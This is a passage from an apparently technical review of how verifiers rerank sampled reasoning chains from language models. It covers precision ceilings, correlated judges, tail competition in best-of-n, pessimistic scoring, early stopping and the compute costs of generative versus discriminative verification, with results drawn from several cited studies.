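| Weighted voting, 25 chains sampled for diversity | 60.6 | 14,655 | 248.8 |
| Beam search using V | 46.0 | 19,837 | 338.9 |
| Beam search using Q, then majority voting | 60.7 | 12,639 | 216.5 |
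| VGSC, α = 1 | 59.5 | 10,138 | 194.5 |
| VGSC, α = 10 | 63.1 | 15,179 | 290.2 |

VGSC beat weighted voting by 3.7 points with about 15% more compute at α = 10, and matched it with 23% less compute at α = 1. Beam search using V did worse than a single unsteered chain. Part of the benefit does not require steering, since sampling designed to produce varied chains improved weighted voting by 1.2 points.

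The advantage over weighted voting at α = 10 was only 0.6 points on MATH and 1.4 on OlympiadBench, a harder mathematics benchmark. It was 3.3 points on science questions, 4.7 on common-sense questions and 8.3 on logic puzzles, although there were only 100 puzzles. The PRM was trained on data from MATH problems, so reranking came closest on the kind of problems the PRM had seen in training. When Fadeeva and colleagues added random noise to the verifier scores, VGSC generally lost less accuracy than beam search, most clearly on the science questions.

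Steering takes more preparation than reranking. The team trained Q on labels from ten rollouts per partial chain. These labels depend on the generator that continues the chains, so a new generator may need a new Q. The labels require only final answers, and VGSC using Q without V still reached 62.4% at α = 10. However, Q started from the PRM's weights, so it also benefited from the PRM's training on individual steps.

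VGSC can also choose only among the steps the generator proposes, so it can't take a good step if none of the candidates is good. At α = 1, it rejected all five candidates in about 46% of steps and had to fall back on one of them.

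## Why verifier errors limit the gain from more samples

A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct chain, but it also gives the verifier more chances to make a mistake. In the 2021 GSM8K study, Cobbe and colleagues varied the number of chains that their 6-billion-parameter verifier ranked. Accuracy rose as the number increased to 400, then started to fall. They suggested that a large enough search eventually finds "adversarial" solutions, wrong chains that the verifier scores highly, and that past 400 chains this risk outweighs the benefit of a bigger pool.

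Coverage never decreases as n grows, so the verifier's errors must cause the fall. Their effect depends on whether the system only accepts or rejects each chain, or picks the chain with the highest score.

### Verifiers that accept or reject

Some verifiers give only a yes-or-no verdict, such as a test suite that passes or fails a program. A threshold turns any score into such a verdict. Let t be the probability that the verifier accepts a correct chain and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Iyengar derives the success rate of a system that samples n chains and returns one at random from those the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts none, the system gives no answer, which counts as a failure.

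For a single chain, two probabilities matter:

- a = t · p is the probability that the chain is correct and the verifier accepts it.
- s = a + f · (1 − p) is the probability that the verifier accepts it, right or wrong.

If the chains for a problem are independent, the verifier accepts at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. An accepted chain is correct with probability a/s. Multiplying the two gives

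success = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

With p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a is 0.27 and s is 0.34.

| Chains | Coverage | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.79 |

Success levels off at a/s, the precision ceiling, which is 0.794 here. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by a shows what determines it:

a/s = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p) · (f/t))

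Halving f to 0.05 raises the ceiling to 0.89, while raising t to 1 raises it only to 0.81. The ceiling is much lower on hard problems. With the original verifier and p = 0.01, it is 0.08, because accepted wrong chains far outnumber accepted correct ones. Raising it to 0.5 would require reducing f to about 0.009. Hard problems, which need the most samples, therefore also need the most accurate verifier.

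False acceptances matter less in small pools. Iyengar proves that they lower success by at most n · f, so with f = 0.001 and ten chains, the loss is at most one percentage point. False rejections matter less in large pools, which offer other correct chains to accept. On SWE-bench Verified, when a language-model verifier filtered a single attempt per software fault, the share of faults fixed fell from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes and there was no second attempt.

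A system can also sample one chain at a time and stop at the first acceptance. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, show that this takes 1/s chains on average, or about three in the example. If nothing limits how far the selected chains may differ from the generator's usual output, the loss compared with perfect selection is

loss = (1 − p) · (1 − (p/s) · (t − f))

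In the example, this is 0.206, which is 1 minus the precision ceiling. If t equals f, the loss is 1 − p, so the verifier is no better than choosing at random.

### Unit tests that accept wrong programs

Programming benchmarks can test the precision ceiling, because the original tests can serve as the verifier and a more thorough set can reveal its mistakes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used two benchmarks of simple Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They sampled at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task from language models, then used the extended tests of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to check which of the passing programs were correct. For example, one task asks for the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also cut off everything after the decimal point, and the original tests missed this error because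 they contained only whole numbers.

Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more likely to be wrong. For some models, the precision ceiling was lower than GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so they could not match it with any number of attempts.

The share of wrong programs among the accepted ones also grew with the number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues explain this with a model of easy and hard tasks, using values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B. The generator is right 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% on hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. With these values, 84% of programs that pass on the first attempt are correct, but only 38% of those that pass on the fourth are, because by then almost all the tasks without an accepted program are hard.

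Whether extra attempts are worthwhile then depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty for a wrong program equals the benefit of a correct one, the expected reward in this model peaks at two attempts. In the experiments with Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models, the best number of attempts was at most five when the penalty was four times the benefit, and zero when the penalty was high enough. Without a penalty, success in the accept-or-reject case levels off but never falls, so these peaks do not explain the decline after 400 chains.

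In October 2026, Iyengar replicated the link between a model's ability and its false acceptances, but measured f, the share of wrong programs that pass. On HumanEval, f rose with the model's accuracy, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The rank correlation between f and accuracy was 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP.

This is compatible with the 2024 finding that weaker models' passing programs are more often wrong, because a stronger model's mistakes can be harder to catch but much rarer. Suppose two models each write 1,000 programs. The stronger one has p = 0.9 and f = 0.31, so 900 correct and 31 wrong programs pass, and 3% of the passing programs are wrong. The weaker one has p = 0.1 and f = 0.015, so 100 correct and about 14 wrong programs pass, and 12% of the passing programs are wrong.

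For verifiers that output a score, Iyengar attributes the higher f to threshold calibration, because setting a separate threshold for each generator removed the difference in the reward-model comparison described earlier. A fixed test suite has no threshold to adjust, so lowering its f requires better tests.

### Judges that share a mistake

One could try to lower f by asking several judges and accepting a chain only if most of them approve. This can fail when a plausible wrong answer fools most judges, because a majority vote is then even more likely than a single judge to accept it.

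Let T₁ and F₁ be the probabilities that one judge accepts a correct and a wrong chain, and let Tₖ and Fₖ be the same probabilities for a majority of k judges. The precision ceiling depends on the verifier only through the ratio f/t, so k judges lower the ceiling exactly when

Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁

In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of wrong answers each have a 0.75 probability of being accepted by a judge, and the other 40% each have a 0.05 probability. A single judge therefore accepts a wrong answer with probability 0.47. A majority vote of very many judges raises this to 0.60, because it accepts every answer in the first group. Suppose all judges accept the same 90% of correct answers, so that adding judges doesn't change that rate. With p = 0.4, going from one judge to very many then lowers the ceiling from 0.56 to 0.50.

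A higher false-accept rate does not always lower the ceiling. If each judge accepts any correct answer with probability 0.6, a large majority vote accepts all of them. The ceiling then rises from 0.46 to 0.53, even though the vote also accepts more wrong answers.

Iyengar tested the condition on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's answers to MATH-500 and the science questions of GPQA. Each call went to a judge chosen at random from eight language models. The table shows the effect of replacing a single call with a majority vote of nine.

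| Effect of nine calls | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Average precision ceiling | 0.72, unchanged | 0.57 to 0.64 |
| Change in success (points) | −0.3 to +0.1 | +1.2 to +4.8 |

The extra calls did not help on MATH-500, where the ceiling dropped for 61% of problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers there were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A single call accepted a wrong answer 51% of the time. If the judges had erred independently at that rate, six or more would have accepted only about 15% of wrong answers.

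On GPQA, the gain grew with the number of chains, reaching 4.8 points at 64. A forecast of 10.0 points was too high because it used the judges' average error rates, when their error rates actually varied with the difficulty of the question.

### Why the highest score behaves differently

When best-of-n selects from a large pool, its accuracy depends on the few chains the verifier ranks highest. The hypothetical verifier below has only three score levels, and p is again 0.3.

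| Score | Correct chains (% of all) | Wrong chains (% of all) | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.5 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Medium | 24 | 8 | 75% |
| Low | 5.5 | 60.5 | 8% |

If several chains tie for the top score, the system picks one of them at random. Accuracy rises from 0.30 with one chain to 0.62 with five and 0.65 with ten, but falls to 0.58 with 20 and 0.32 with 100. As the number of chains grows further, accuracy approaches 0.25, which is worse than the 0.30 from picking a chain at random. Only 2% of chains get a high score, so a small pool usually contains none, but a pool of 100 contains at least one with probability 0.87.

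Iyengar proves that as n grows, the accuracy of top-score selection approaches the fraction of top-scoring chains that are correct, while the accuracy of choosing randomly among accepted chains approaches the fraction of all accepted chains that are correct. In the example, accepting every chain with a medium or high score and choosing randomly among them would bring accuracy toward 0.72, compared with 0.25 for top-score selection. Top-score selection would do better than random choice if the verifier's highest scores were its most reliable.

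In practice, the better rule varies by task. Iyengar tested top-score selection with scores from Weaver, the combination of weak verifiers described earlier. On MATH-500, this method reached 86% to 93% with 4 to 64 chains, compared with about 81% for selection by the language-model judges. On GPQA, it reached about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge call per chain.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyze best-of-n through score ranks, since only the order of the scores affects the choice. Let Q(u) be the accuracy of chains at rank u, where u runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. The best of n chains has a rank below u with probability uⁿ, so

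accuracy = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du

With 64 chains, the selected chain scores in the top 1% almost half the time. A proof shows that accuracy can fall as n grows only if Q falls somewhere. If Q rises and then falls near the top, accuracy has a single peak.

Tests with few chains per problem can miss a verifier fault that affects only the highest scores. If the fault is confined to the top 0.1% of scores, it changes accuracy by at most one percentage point when the verifier selects from ten chains. With 3,000 chains, the selected chain comes from that top 0.1% in 95% of cases. A verifier can have such a fault and still have a high AUROC.

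### Competition between the tails

In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) analyze best-of-n by comparing the highest-scoring correct chain with the highest-scoring wrong one. Best-of-n succeeds if the correct one scores higher. If each chain is correct with probability p, a pool of n chains contains about np correct chains and n(1 − p) wrong ones.

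The first extra chain depends on ordinary comparisons. If a random correct chain outscores a random wrong one with probability A, going from one chain to two changes accuracy by

p(1 − p)(2A − 1)

This is positive whenever A is above one half. With many chains, the result depends on how often correct and wrong chains get extremely high scores (the upper tails of the two score distributions). Combining the two conditions gives four patterns.

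| Usually higher in a random pair | Dominates the highest scores | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct chain | Correct chains | Rises toward 1 |
| Wrong chain | Correct chains | Falls, then rises toward 1 |
| Correct chain | Wrong chains | Rises, then falls toward 0 |
| Wrong chain | Wrong chains | Falls toward 0 |

If neither group dominates the highest scores, accuracy approaches a value between 0 and 1.

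Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions show how the third pattern can arise. Let correct and wrong chains have mean scores μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. The highest of m Gaussian scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln m), so the standard deviation matters more and more as m grows. If correct chains have the higher mean but wrong chains have the larger spread, accuracy first rises and then falls. Using n in place of m for both groups and setting the two highest scores equal gives the crossover:

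n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

With a difference of 1 between the means and 0.3 between the standard deviations, n* is about 259. This is a rough estimate of how many chains it takes for the top wrong score to catch up with the top correct one. Accuracy may peak at a different number. The formula also ignores p. If the standard deviations are 1 and 1.3, p is 0.3, and the approximation uses the actual numbers of correct and wrong chains, the top wrong score is already slightly ahead with ten chains.

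Small errors in the estimated standard deviations also change n* greatly. If the difference between them is 0.4 instead of 0.3, n* is 23, and if it is 0.2, n* is about 270,000.

Even when correct chains dominate the highest scores, progress can be slow. A perfect selector fails with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially. With Gaussian scores, the failure rate shrinks roughly as a power of n:

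failure rate ≈ constant · n^(−(r² − 1)), with r = σ_c / σ_w

This leaves out factors that change more slowly. At r = 1.2, halving the failure rate would take about five times as many chains.

Gui and colleagues also show how the shape of a verifier's errors affects the top scores. They treat each score as the chain's true quality plus a random error. Suppose quality is 1 for a correct chain and 0 for a wrong one, and p is 0.3.

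- With Gaussian errors, very large errors are so rare that an extreme score almost always belongs to a correct chain, and accuracy approaches 1.
- With Laplace errors, whose tails shrink more slowly, a very high score is only a fixed number of times as likely for a correct chain as for a wrong one. If the error scale is 1, that number is about 2.7, and accuracy levels off at 0.54.
- With heavy-tailed errors, such as those of a Student's t distribution, an extreme score is almost as likely for a wrong chain as for a correct one. Accuracy eventually returns to 0.3.

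All three results assume that errors have the same distribution for correct and wrong chains. If errors are larger for wrong chains, best-of-n can do worse than a random choice even when the errors are Gaussian. This agrees with the tail-competition analysis. In one simulation where accuracy declined, the verifier still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

### How often accuracy falls in practice

Yano and colleagues tested their theory on the chains that Brown and colleagues released, with 10,000 chains for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and generator. They scored the chains with six reward models. In 71% of cases, correct chains had the higher mean score and wrong chains had the larger spread of scores. The Gaussian theory predicts that accuracy in these cases will eventually fall as more chains are sampled.

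Yet for the four reward models with detailed results, accuracy over all problems was still rising at 8,192 chains. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 33.5% at 32 chains to 39.5% at 8,192. Many of the predicted declines may occur only with more chains than that, or may never occur because the scores are not Gaussian. For a smaller Skywork model on MATH problems, the wrong chains' scores passed a goodness-of-fit test for a Gaussian distribution on only 23% of problems.

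On the problems where accuracy fell, it dropped from 15.7% to 4.9% with the same 8-billion-parameter reward model. These figures overstate the risk because they leave out every problem where accuracy didn't fall. A sample of 8,192 chains from a pool of 10,000 usually includes the pool's highest-scoring chain, so a single overrated chain can cause most of the drop on a problem.

Gui and colleagues also found few declines when they examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 chains per problem. The top-scoring eighth of chains was less accurate than the average chain in only six of the 65 combinations, all on MBPP+, the programming benchmark. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two chains and was 5.9 points lower at 32. With three other reward models, best-of-n was worse than a random choice from the start, and accuracy dropped by 7.6 to 17.1 points.

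A second test used 256 chains per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K and MATH-500. None of the four reward models showed a statistically clear decline when given both the question and the answer. When Tulu-3 8B received only the answer, its MATH-500 accuracy peaked at four chains and was 6.0 points lower at 256. Hiding the question but keeping the usual input format did not produce a clear decline, so the unfamiliar format may have contributed to the drop.

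### Softer selection and pessimistic scores

One overrated chain can spoil best-of-n selection, so a simple remedy is to avoid relying entirely on the top score. Verifier-weighted voting does this when a program can compare the answers. Softened best-of-n also works for proofs and essays. In a common version, the system picks chain i with probability proportional to exp(sᵢ / θ), where sᵢ is the chain's score and θ controls the randomness.

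In the bike problem, a wrong chain scored 0.95, two correct chains scored 0.90 and 0.60, and two more wrong chains scored 0.30 and 0.20. Best-of-n always returns the wrong answer here, while softened best-of-n with θ = 0.1 returns a correct chain 39% of the time. In the original version, where the overrated chain scored 0.35, softening does little harm because it still returns a correct chain 99% of the time. But if a correct chain scored only slightly higher than a wrong one, softened best-of-n would often return the wrong one.

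Gui and colleagues compared a rank-based version with ordinary best-of-32. The rank-based version scored 0.7 points higher on average across the 65 combinations, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 1.6. It scored 9.2 points higher on the six combinations with unreliable top scores.

Pessimistic scoring lowers the scores of unusual chains, on which a verifier is more likely to be wrong. In a method called caution, Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's hidden states for typical chains. The network predicts poorly when a chain is unlike those in its training data, so its prediction error α serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The new score is

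pessimistic score = r − λ · α

where r is the reward model's score and λ sets the size of the penalty. The training chains need no correctness labels.

The team trained the network on chains for GSM8K problems and tested it on GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. They sampled up to 512 chains from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and scored them with an open reward model called OASST. Each cell in the table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

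| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K but did not remove it, although Yu and colleagues describe the improvement as monotonic. On the other two benchmarks, the penalty alone did better than the penalty combined with the reward model's score.

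Some of the penalty's benefit may come from detecting whether an answer follows the expected format. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The answer lacked the required final-answer format, which the team considers a likely reason for the penalty. The same penalty could apply to a correct chain that uses an unusual method.

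A more complex network predicted the reward model's hidden states better, but it made selection less accurate because it also predicted them well for unusual chains. Replacing those hidden states with the output of a random network worked much worse. At λ = 0.8, accuracy on GSM8K with 512 chains was 74.9% with the random network and 81.0% with the hidden states.

### Stopping early and checking the top scores

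Limiting the number of chains avoids the decline more directly. Yano and colleagues estimate a stopping point from the scores alone. After sampling at least 32 chains, their method fits two Gaussian curves to the scores and takes the one with the higher mean to represent correct chains. If the other curve has the larger spread, the method calculates n* and stops sampling once the number of chains reaches it. The table shows accuracy with a limit of 8,192 chains. The last two columns cover only the problems where accuracy fell.

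| Reward model | All problems, no stopping | All problems, early stopping | Computation saved | Declining problems, no stopping | Declining problems, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3 | 37.3 | 27.6% | 3.7 | 7.9 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-4B | 37.5 | 37.6 | 21.0% | 17.9 | 20.0 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 39.5 | 39.4 | 27.9% | 4.9 | 8.6 |
| Allen AI, Llama-3.1-8B | 34.3 | 35.0 | 32.0% | 5.7 | 11.6 |

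Early stopping roughly doubled accuracy for three of the reward models on the problems where accuracy declined with more samples, but recovered only part of the loss. Its main benefit is saving computation with almost no change in overall accuracy.

The method depends on correct chains having a higher mean score than wrong ones, which was false in 11.1% of cases. In most of these, the spreads would keep the method from stopping early. In 1.4% of all cases, wrong chains had the higher mean and correct chains had the larger spread, so stopping early could prevent a later recovery. Requiring the two means to differ by at least 1 reduced this share to 0.4%, but it also excluded some cases in which stopping would help.

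A developer with labelled chains can instead check the accuracy of the top-scoring chains before deployment. Gui and colleagues propose measuring the tail excess, which is the accuracy of the top-scoring chains minus the accuracy of all chains. If 50% of all chains are correct but only 40% of the top-scoring eighth are, the tail excess is −10 points, which suggests that large pools may do harm. The developer then caps n at the value that works best on the labelled chains.

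They tested the check by choosing caps on half of the problems for each combination of task and reward model and measuring the result on the other half. A negative tail excess predicted where a cap would help (AUROC 0.983). The verifier's pairwise ranking accuracy predicted this about as well (0.972), so the tail measurement's main advantage is that it relates directly to the number of chains.

Capping n only for the six combinations with a negative tail excess improved accuracy on those six by 9.2 points compared with always using 32 chains, the same gain as for softened best-of-n. Averaged over all 65 combinations, the gain was 0.85 points. Where accuracy fell as soon as a second chain was added, the best cap is n = 1, which means not using the reward model for selection.

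The check applies only to the generator, verifier and task that supplied the labelled chains, and only to pools no larger than those tested. With 32 chains per problem, it could not have detected a decline that begins at 400.

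## What reranking gains and what it costs in computation

The same reranking system can appear to gain 17 percentage points or 2, depending on the baseline. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 chains per problem from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, and scored them with a 1.5-billion-parameter discriminative verifier trained on answer-match labels. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

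| Test | One chain | Majority voting | Best-of-32 | Weighted voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 67.0 | 83.4 | 79.1 | 85.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9 | 66.6 | 60.8 | 68.8 |
| LiveBench Math | 62.1 | 67.0 | 64.1 | 67.5 |
| GPQA | 56.9 | 63.5 | 63.9 | 65.0 |

On AIME 2025, majority voting, which needs no verifier, scores 14.7 points higher than a single chain. Weighting the votes with the verifier adds another 2.2 points, for a total gain of 16.9. Best-of-32 scores 8.9 points higher than a single chain but 5.8 points lower than majority voting, so using the verifier this way is worse than not using it. A comparison with a single chain alone would not show this.

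### Choosing a baseline

Majority voting over the same chains is the best baseline for measuring what a verifier adds, because both methods use the same computation to generate chains. Coverage, the accuracy that perfect selection would reach, shows how much a better verifier could still add. A single chain is the right baseline for deciding whether to sample repeatedly. It is also the only simple baseline for proofs and essays, where voting is impossible.

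None of these baselines accounts for the computation that reranking uses. A developer could instead use that computation to sample more chains for the vote, run a larger model or generate one longer chain.

If the verifier is a more capable model than the generator, the verifier's own answers are another baseline for reranking, because it may be solving the problem instead of selecting among the candidates. *Selecting or Solving?* measured how much five verifiers gained from seeing the candidate answers to questions about videos, and the weakest verifier gained the most. Some gains did come from selection, as on the TempCompass benchmark, where a verifier built on a different model from the generator beat majority voting by 7.94 points.

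### The 30-fold comparison of 2021

In the original GSM8K study, Cobbe and colleagues found that sampling 100 chains from a 6-billion-parameter generator and using a verifier of the same size to pick one slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. They described the gain as equivalent to a 30-fold increase in model size.

If all chains are equally long, the small system used about seven times as many operations as the 175-billion-parameter model. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. The small system wrote 100 chains with 6 billion parameters and read them with another 6 billion, while the large model wrote only one chain. The small system needed far less memory, though, since its two models had 12 billion parameters in total.

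The comparison also gave the large model only one attempt, and it predates majority voting as a standard baseline. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated that a fine-tuned model answering once would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K. In 2022, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 reached 80.0% with a majority vote among 100 chains. The 30-fold figure therefore describes the models and training methods of 2021 and is not a general measure of how much model size reranking can replace.

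### Gains over majority voting in 2025 and 2026

*One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the generator as its own verifier. While writing a chain, a language model stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens in a key-value cache. The method inserts one special token that uses this cache and a small set of added weights to produce a score. The added weights are switched off during generation, so the chains do not change.

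Training requires only answer-match labels. For a chain of T tokens with label y, the target score after t tokens is

target = 0.5 + (y − 0.5) · t / T

It starts at 0.5 and moves linearly to 1 for a correct chain or 0 for an incorrect one. The system picks an answer by discarding the lower-scoring half of 128 chains and taking a weighted vote among the rest.

| Generator and test | One chain | Majority voting | One-token verifier | Coverage |
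|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 60.3 | 75.4 | 83.3 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, AIME 2025 | 46.7 | 66.5 | 69.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 26.3 | 44.2 | 46.6 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 19.3 | 28.4 | 33.9 | 57.0 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 51.8 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 83.8 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B, AIME 2025 | 36.4 | 41.8 | 49.6 | 68.8 |

Reranking beats voting by 2.3 to 7.9 points and closes 9% to 49% of the gap to perfect selection. Zhuang and colleagues averaged 64 runs, which reduces the noise from sampling chains but not the uncertainty from having only 30 problems per test. On a test that size, 2.3 points is less than one problem.

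The verifier was trained on each generator's own chains, and verifiers trained on other data did worse. AceMath-RM-7B, an openly available ORM, scored lower than plain voting in four of the six settings. It scored 67.7% on AIME 2024 with Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the generator, which is 7.4 points better than a single chain but 7.8 points worse than voting.

Toshniwal and colleagues at NVIDIA report results for two strong open reasoning models from 2025. Each model selected among 64 of its own chains using GenSelect, which compares several chains in one prompt. The researchers repeated the selection 32 times and took a majority vote among the results.

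| Generator and test | One chain | Majority voting | GenSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, AIME 2024 | 85.9 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, AIME 2025 | 80.5 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, Harvard-MIT contests | 67.5 | 82.1 | 85.7 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2024 | 78.1 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 67.2 | 76.7 | 73.3 |
| QwQ-32B, Harvard-MIT contests | 56.1 | 64.3 | 70.4 |

Each AIME difference is at most one problem. The Harvard-MIT results are more reliable because they cover 196 problems. Over all 256 problems, GenSelect raised DeepSeek-R1-0528's score to 87.1%, from 84.0% with voting, and QwQ-32B's to 73.0%, from 68.4%.

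With a 1.5-billion-parameter generator, Kim and colleagues found that majority voting did worse than every verifier on all five of their mathematics benchmarks. Weighting the votes by a 7-billion-parameter PRM's scores also did worse than taking that PRM's top-scoring chain. Montgomery and colleagues found the reverse on three of their four tests with a 32-billion-parameter generator.

The generators in these studies are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. Selection has less room to improve a stronger generator's score on the same test, as is already the case for DeepSeek-R1-0528 on AIME 2024, so these gains may not carry over to the strongest models.

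### Time, operations and memory

Montgomery and colleagues timed each stage in seconds per problem on AIME 2025, using a single H100 data-center GPU. The generative verifier was Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that wrote two checks per chain.

| Chains | Writing the chains | Discriminative scoring | Generative scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 273 | 0.05 | 552 |
| 4 | 288 | 0.21 | 657 |
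| 32 | 1,434 | 1.66 | 3,424 |
| 128 | 5,514 | 6.65 | 13,161 |

Four chains take 6% longer than one because the GPU processes them in parallel. With larger pools, the GPU reaches capacity, and doubling the number of chains nearly doubles the time. Spreading the chains over more GPUs would reduce the time but not the total computation.

Discriminative scoring takes little computing time because a model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once but must write new tokens one at a time. For 32 chains, scoring took 2.0% as many operations as generation and only 0.1% as much time. The verifier was also much smaller than the generator and read only the final write-up of each solution, not the long reasoning before it. Heimdall needed over 50% more operations than generation even with a single check per chain.

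Lee and colleagues report much shorter scoring times than Heimdall's, which were about 107 seconds per chain. For MMLU-Pro chains from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their normalised time is 0.0005 seconds per chain for the discriminative ORM and 0.0571 seconds for the generative one, which writes ten checks. The time generative verification takes therefore varies greatly with the length of the checks, the model and the hardware.

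Reranking also takes memory to hold the verifier's weights, unless the verifier shares the generator's, and a separate key-value cache for each chain in progress. Moving this data to the processor can take longer than the arithmetic. *UNISCALE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore converts memory traffic into an equivalent number of operations and adds it to the arithmetic. In its tests of sampling and search with Qwen3 models, arithmetic came to 667 trillion operations and the total to 4,851 trillion, so memory traffic accounted for 86% of the total.

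### Abandoning weak chains early

A verifier that can score unfinished chains can reduce the computation used for generation. One rule that Zhuang and colleagues tested drops the lower-scoring half of the chains after every 300 tokens, which reduces 128 chains to one after 2,100 tokens. If a full chain has 6,000 tokens, the system generates about 80,000 tokens instead of 768,000, a saving of 90%.

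The saving comes with a large loss of accuracy. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct on AIME 2024, this rule scored 67.0%, compared with 75.4% for a vote among 128 full chains and 60.3% for one chain. A fairer comparison is a vote among about 13 full chains, which would also use 80,000 tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, figures from Montgomery and colleagues imply that a vote among four chains added about nine points on the same test, more than the 6.7 points that halving added with Qwen.

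Huang and colleagues use a more cautious rule. Their verifier is a PRM, and a chain's score is the average of its step scores. Once one chain has finished, the system drops any unfinished chain that could not overtake the best finished one even with perfect scores on its remaining steps. Suppose the best finished chain has 10 steps and a score of 0.90, and the system allows 12 steps. A chain that averages 0.75 after 6 steps can reach at most (6 × 0.75 + 6 × 1) / 12 = 0.875, so the system drops it. The rule cut total computation by 79% and lowered accuracy from 65.4% to 64.5%. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable because the step limit also cuts off long chains that might have succeeded.

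Kim and colleagues stop all the chains as soon as one provisional answer's score passes a threshold. Whenever a chain reaches the word "Wait", where reasoning models often begin to re-check their work, the system prompts it for a provisional answer and scores that answer alongside the others. On MATH with 64 chains, their multi-sequence verifier took less than half the time to match the best accuracy of verifiers that score chains separately. Scoring this often requires a fast verifier. Theirs takes 0.006 seconds for 16 chains, while GenSelect takes about 130 seconds.

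### When a more accurate verifier is worth its cost

In the 14-subject comparison by Lee and colleagues, the generative ORM scored 3.6 points higher on average than the discriminative one. They recommend a generative verifier when reliability matters most, as in medicine and law, and a discriminative one when time or computation is limited. Generative verifiers also need less training data. When they trained each verifier on only one subject, the discriminative ones lost much more accuracy than the generative ones.

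A more expensive verifier also has to be a better use of the computation than extra chains. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, tested this by using one model both to write chains and to check them. If a check is λ times as long as a chain, then S chains with V checks each cost

C = S · (1 + λV)

where the cost of one chain is 1. Their fine-tuned verifiers wrote checks up to twice as long as a chain. At λ = 2, one chain with 32 checks costs as much as 65 chains without any.

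The usual comparison counts only the chains. By that measure, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, best-of-n with 32 checks per chain needed a quarter as many chains as majority voting to match its accuracy. When Singhi and colleagues also counted the checks, best-of-n needed eight times as much computation as majority voting to match it. The table gives the extra computation for each generator, relative to majority voting.

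| Generator and test | To match the vote | To beat the vote | Gain at that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

The tests were small, with 128 MATH problems and 30 from AIME. They also used best-of-n, and a weighted vote might have made better use of the same checks. Still, for every model, checking became the better use of computation only after voting had stopped improving. With Llama-3.1-8B, that happened at around 128 chains.

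Singhi and colleagues also estimated how to divide a growing compute budget, C. The best number of chains grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per chain as C^0.39. With ten times the budget, a system should therefore sample about 3.7 times as many chains and write about 2.5 times as many checks for each.

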